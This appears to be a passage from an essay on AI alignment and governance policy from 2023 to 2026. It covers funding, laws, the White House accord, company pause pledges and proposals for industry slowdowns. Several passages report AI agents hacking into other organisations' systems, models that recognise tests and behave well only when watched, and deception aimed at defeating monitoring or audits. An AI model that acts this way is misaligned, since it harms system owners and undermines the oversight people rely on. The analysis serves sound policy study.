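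The total is large for the field. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* converts it to $34 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy recommended for its deep-learning alignment projects in April 2022. Only some of the money is public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

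When a fund takes money from the companies whose products it studies, those companies might influence its work. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect how the fund selects projects, and that independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. But it also said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs enormous computing power and the most advanced models. If that is true, a government can pay for some alignment research but needs the developers' cooperation for the rest, even if they have no influence over which projects it funds.

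Officials gave two reasons for spending the money. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said that highly capable misaligned systems could act in ways people cannot control. The UK government's launch announcement said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust, and so keep Britain competitive. The commercial reason may be more durable, since it appeals to ministers who doubt that AI could escape control. It could also favour work that makes systems look trustworthy.

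The institute's definition of alignment research is wider than Christiano's. It covers how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Under this definition, a grant could fund work on the well-meaning system that switched off the vaccine freezer, or on a method for containing a system that nobody has managed to align. The institute also calls alignment "a crucial subset" of a larger challenge, which is being confident that powerful systems will do what people intend when the stakes are high. Institutions can help to provide that confidence, but the challenge is not the same thing as governance, so the institute is not claiming that governance contains alignment.

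The grants show how wide the definition is in practice. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible to reduce the risk of hidden agendas. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. Today's methods can produce a strong model, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible models they will get. Silverstein and Ganguli's method is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned results.

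A project led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is harder to classify as either technical safety or governance. They study how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what designers gain by making a system remember some things and forget others. They also aim to design institutions and rules for AI systems already in use. Dafoe hoped in 2022 that social scientists would help with alignment, and a fund for alignment research is now paying them to do it.

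The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a second British public programme in the area. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and others working on how such systems would fit into society.

Public funding does not by itself make alignment a part of governance, just as government funding for cancer biology does not make cell biology a branch of health policy. The fund is a good example of what Dafoe called for in his 2018 definition, an institution that makes it more likely that somebody finds a technique. But it covers only the first half of what Dafoe wanted, because the grant terms do not oblige developers to use the result if one of the 60 projects succeeds.

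### Malfunctions and systemic risks

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote the review's second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use is the same as misuse. Malfunctions correspond to accidents, and include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. The freezer and the pretender would be in the same category because neither harm needs a malicious user, although they need different remedies. In this scheme, misalignment is one cause of one kind of malfunction.

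"Systemic" and "structural" risk mean different things. The experts call a risk systemic if its effects spread across a whole society, such as effects on jobs or on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with how a harm arises, rather than where it falls. If a company skips its tests because a rival is weeks behind, and its model then escapes control, the cause is structural, but the experts would classify the event as a malfunction. They discuss competition between developers mainly as an obstacle to managing risks. This approach fits Clarke and Whittlestone's view of structure as a perspective on any risk, but it leaves no obvious place for a war that starts because AI has made one side's submarines easy to find.

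The experts also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This matters to every law and agreement that relies on testing, because test results may reflect behaviour that the model shows only in tests.

### What the laws require

One of the recitals that explain the purpose of the European Union's AI Act repeats the Bletchley wording about control and alignment with human intent almost exactly. The Act's binding part requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (which include misuse and loss of control), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but it doesn't require a model to be aligned.

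A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can show that it complies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. It also directs companies to consider whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, the kind of failure Hammond and colleagues described.

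Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide what level of each risk is acceptable, justify that level, and show that the model stays within it. Often it must also bring in independent evaluators. The company therefore proposes the standard for loss of control, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can dispute it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

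This is the closest any of these governments has come to regulating alignment itself. Disagreements between a company and the AI Office will be difficult to resolve. Both can count how often a model helps a tester with a dangerous chemical recipe, but they have no comparable way to measure how likely the model is to resist being switched off in untested circumstances. Without one, the company's engineers, who know the model best, will have a large say in what counts as good evidence.

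California took a lighter approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. The plan must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the danger that such a model gets around the people overseeing it.

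The state doesn't decide whether the plan is good enough, so a company may set a low standard if it publishes and follows it. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company required to publish a plan.

The incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 are specific about alignment. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and one type of incident is a model deceiving its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. The duty to report begins only when somebody notices the deception, so the law works best against models whose deception is easy to detect.

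New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, is, as amended, similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a higher maximum penalty, $3 million for repeated violations. Like California's law, it requires developers to tell the public what they are doing about control but lets them choose the method.

### "Monitor the capabilities and alignment"

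The US federal government has relied on promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29 he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

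Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. The companies promise controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and use. The areas to watch include chemical threats, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The companies also promise that their models won't hack into computer systems or gain unintended access. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them independently, and a board committee is to oversee everyone involved.

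The companies promise to monitor alignment without defining the word, and the list of areas narrows that promise. A model that quietly favoured its developer's political friends might be badly misaligned in a way that has nothing to do with viruses or computer networks. Monitoring alignment is also a weaker commitment than achieving it. The only result the companies promise is that their models won't break into computer systems, and other people can check that afterwards without knowing what a model was trying to do.

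Outside auditors are to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If an auditor stages 100 break-ins and the company's monitor catches 95, the auditor can honestly report that the monitor works, but the test covers only the kinds of break-in that people could imagine. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being watched, the monitor has nothing to catch and the auditor's report is just as favourable. An auditor can still usefully find that a company never switched its monitor on.

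According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". But the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

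According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with officials to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the alignment controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are to follow by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

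Alongside the accord, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

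Clayton has suggested holding developers responsible for what their AI agents do, a rule that avoids the question of alignment. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton, asked about cases like this, said that if a company's product hacks a website, "you are responsible", and rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer.

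A court could apply such a rule without deciding whether an agent had misunderstood its instructions or pursued its own aim. The rule would also make the developer bear more of the harm, which would give it reason to accept a higher alignment tax. But Clayton made the remark in an interview, and it has no legal force. Even as law, the rule would have the same limits as any liability rule, though those limits hardly matter in a case involving twenty half-finished visa forms.

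### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Before the next meeting, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu on unresolved questions, including what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end.

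Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without one (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

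Keeping a person involved has little to do with alignment. The rule limits what people may hand over to machines, so it would apply even to a weapon perfectly aligned with its general's aims. It does address the danger of war between great powers, which was on Dafoe's list in 2018 and which the European and American laws barely address. How much protection the rule gives depends on what counts as "involved", since an officer with only thirty seconds to approve a strike is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

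The incident channel is more closely connected with alignment. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined agents from one of the two countries breaking into the other's sensitive infrastructure, and doubted that either government would know how to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In that case, a technical failure creates the danger and mistrust between the governments makes it worse. Halving the number of such failures would reduce the risk of escalation by about as much as halving the chance that each one escalates, so alignment research and diplomacy are substitutes in Dafoe's sense. They may also be complements, because a government could give a more believable explanation over the hotline if its engineers could show what the agent had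 been trying to do.

### Why no government requires an aligned model

None of these laws and agreements obliges a developer to show that its model is trying to do what people want. One explanation is that nobody knows how. The Alignment Project calls today's methods for training and controlling AI "likely insufficient" for future systems. If a parliament required alignment now, its inspectors would have only tests that a misaligned model could pass by appearing aligned. The record fits well with Critch's remark that lawmakers demand only what looks achievable.

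The other explanation is that some governments don't want to regulate. Reporting an incident requires no scientific breakthrough. California has required it since January 2026, and European law requires it too. The US government was still studying the idea in the autumn, after AI agents had broken into other people's systems over the summer. Trump has said openly that he doesn't want rules to hold back an industry competing with China. Politics therefore explains much of why the federal rules are so much weaker than California's or Europe's, although the lack of any legal standard for alignment is due to the state of the science.

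The record therefore does not clearly support either side. Officials now pay for alignment research, name misalignment in a code of practice and ask for auditors to check how companies monitor it. This is governance acting on alignment, as Dafoe wanted, and it supports the view that governance contains alignment. But officials rely on the developer whenever they need to know whether a model is aligned. The company proposes the acceptable level of risk in Europe, notices the deception in California, and hires the auditor under the White House accord.

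Better science would reduce that dependence more in some places than in others. If one of the British grants produced a reliable test for hidden aims, the European Commission could use its existing powers to ask for the results, but the White House would have to ask the six companies to add the test to their accord.

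## Alignment researchers and AI developers turn to governance, 2023–2026

By 2024 MIRI no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It had once seemed to consider dealing with most existing institutions almost a waste of effort, but in its *April 2024 Newsletter* it made public communication and policy change its top priority. It had also grown more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to halt development of the most capable AI models for a very long time.

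MIRI's communications strategy was blunter. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believed that nothing less would stop misaligned, smarter-than-human systems from destroying humanity. This is an awkward request to make of policymakers, who, as MIRI acknowledged, mostly work by compromise. A clean-air campaign that wins half its demands still does some good, but by MIRI's reasoning, a shutdown that leaves out one major power might achieve almost nothing, because the disaster could start there.

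MIRI continued alignment research on a smaller scale. In its strategy update, it wrote about giving the research field more time and said it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. A member of MIRI's communications team later said that MIRI had added a Technical Governance Team to its research and was doing much less alignment work than before.

MIRI's reasons support the view that alignment depends on governance, but not that it is part of governance. Alignment researchers need time, and MIRI thought governments were most likely to provide it. MIRI had previously responded to the lack of an alignment technique by looking for one, but it now saw that lack as a reason to stop AI development.

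The switch to policy is limited evidence that institutions will be effective, because researchers may switch only because they have lost confidence in alignment work. Suppose MIRI's staff once thought that a year of their alignment work would raise humanity's chances of survival by 1 percentage point, and a year of policy work by 0.2. If their estimate for alignment work falls to 0.1, they should move to policy even if their opinion of policy hasn't changed.

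### From a measurement to a decision

A worldwide shutdown would require a way to detect secret training, and milder policies need technical tools too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Oxford, MIT, GovAI and elsewhere, defines "technical AI governance" as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can help people identify where intervention is needed, judge whether a proposed measure would be effective, and enforce rules or reward compliance.

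Evaluators measure what a model can do or tends to do, so that officials know which models a rule should cover. Verification shows whether a developer is telling the truth, for instance about which model it trained in a data centre. Monitoring continues after a decision and may reveal that a model behaves worse with customers than it did in tests.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by "perplexity" and use that measure to agree on limits that nobody would cross until people could monitor AI better (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

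A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score is better. The model in this example would score about 0.69 if OpenAI takes natural logarithms. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8.

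Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70. The score falls as training proceeds, so a company can watch its new model approach the limit. At 0.70, the company must stop training until it shows that it has reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

The score itself is open to doubt. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with scores from other companies' data. A developer could appear to stay above the limit by measuring its model on unusually unpredictable code.

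Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a company does after the first stage of training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Partly for this reason, Pachocki wanted developers to use other measurements alongside perplexity.

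Publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, a drawback Pachocki accepted. In the 2013 race model, moderately hostile teams that already know their own capability are less likely to cause a disaster when they can also see each other's, which gives some reason to think this openness is safe.

A company that claims to have reached a milestone also has to convince other people. One method is a "safety case", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer has to show why it expects no serious fault, rather than leaving somebody else to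 find one, as an ordinary test does. A regulator can reject the argument without proving that the model is dangerous.

Pachocki wanted shared standards for challenging safety cases before anyone uses a new model. But he expected current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as models become more aware that they are being tested. A well-organised safety case could then rest on evidence from a model that was only pretending to be aligned.

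This work falls under both safety and governance, which Dafoe distinguished in 2018. Measuring perplexity is engineering, but it doesn't make any model safer, and the reason to publish the result is to support a rule. A better monitor serves both purposes, because engineers need it to find out what their model is doing, and those applying the rule need it to decide whether the engineers may continue. Safety and governance had overlapped before, but by 2026 some of the most important decisions in the field depended on work that combined them.

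### A pledge to pause, and its removal

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to accept the alignment tax. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the precautions each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before its models reached the next level.

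Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment and relies instead on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

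Anthropic was therefore also claiming that a careful developer can make the world less safe by taking on the tax alone. Suppose a careful developer has a 60 percent chance of building a dangerous system first, and a careless rival has the other 40 percent. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent when the careful developer wins and 20 percent when the rival does, the overall chance is 11 percent.

A pause would let the careful developer reduce its own risk from 5 to 2 percent. If the pause also lowers its chance of finishing first to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to 12.8 percent, and Anthropic's argument holds. If that chance falls only to 55 percent, the overall risk drops to 10.1 percent, and the pause is worthwhile. The break-even point is 50 percent. So the argument applies to a long pause when a careless rival is close behind, but it doesn't justify refusing every pause. It also depends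 on the developer being right that it is the careful one, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some of them now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. If they are right, the harm extends beyond Anthropic, because developers would need to trust each other's promises to slow down together.

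The old policy had a lasting effect. GovAI says such voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. California and New York made it a legal duty to publish a safety plan, but did not adopt the pledge to stop. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required. A company can withdraw those extra practices, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

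In June, within four months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic called for mandatory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft before they fly. Until then it had mostly supported transparency laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The new position is consistent with Anthropic's argument in February, since a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of taking precautions alone. An established company might also want such a rule if it could afford the tests more easily than newcomers could.

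### The summer incidents and the call to slow down

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On September 28 it also halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised concerns. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests.

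Shelving a finished model is about as clearly as a company can pay the alignment tax, because it has already spent the money on training and then gives up the sales. But OpenAI may also have been protecting itself. Few customers want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and a bad launch soon after the summer's incidents would have embarrassed the company. This case therefore doesn't show whether a developer would pay the tax only to prevent harm to other people, which is the hard test.

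That same month, Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2016 paper on accidents and now ran Anthropic, argued that the whole industry should slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which links to a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that the agents in OpenAI's July incident had done little damage only because they weren't more capable.

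Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI wanted "a very long time", largely because it expects alignment to be harder than he does. If MIRI is right, a year or two would be far too short.

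Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals and could hinder the second step, so he wanted governments to help. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* reports that he listed four possible levels of international agreement: banning clearly dangerous uses, testing models before release, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. He thought the last was unlikely soon, because the parties would struggle to verify it and might cheat.

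Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident, because it began in a test.

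Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both treated a slowdown as a way for one side to win the race, so companies that want to slow down can't arrange it without governments.

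### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

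Six weeks is a large part of the lead that a developer can expect. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

A delay of fixed length gives up more progress as AI speeds up its own development. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

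Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wanted the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic was volunteering for about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept under a common rule. The gap is a rough indication of how much competition shortens the delay a willing developer will adopt on its own, though Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait, and Amodei may have wanted to try a short one first.

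Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and presented slower progress as a risk to investors. The blogger accepts that there probably was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company released two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay didn't stop it from selling up-to-date products that autumn.

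WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may not have expected the delay to hurt the company, or may even have liked it. But Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. One day's price change can't show how much each contributed, or how much the delay will hurt Anthropic if a rival pulls ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and November 18.

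It is also unclear how much the delay improved alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs make a model harder to steal, but they don't make it better aligned. Nobody has a comparable count for hidden goals in models, so a company under pressure to show results may find security work easier to justify than alignment work.

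Amodei believes that competition can also push companies toward safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. If this is right, safety practices help a company hire better staff, which offsets part of the tax. His evidence is his own experience, and candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that a leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

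Evaluators working inside the companies could settle some of these doubts, such as whether a training run started when the company said it did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give evaluators this access. Mowshowitz says it is less than an employee has, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators therefore depend partly on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate.

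### Law or agreement

Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They wanted common standards so that a cautious company would not fall behind.

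They also argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. For example, an aligned system might redesign a country's power grid in a way that no engineer can follow. Even if the system was trying to do exactly what people wanted and the new grid worked, nobody could tell whether it had misunderstood them until something failed. Better alignment wouldn't remove this problem, so someone would have to decide how large a gap in understanding to allow, and OpenAI left that decision to society.

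OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should enforce such limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relied on an agreement between laboratories and didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei wanted a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before new models help to build their successors. The law would also let regulators block a model's training as well as its release. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

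Both proposals drew criticism from people who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The bill is closer than either proposal to what MIRI has wanted since 2024. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. This complaint is a version of Dafoe's political control problem, applied to the regulator. Le Pogam also expected the large laboratories to write the rules in their own favour.
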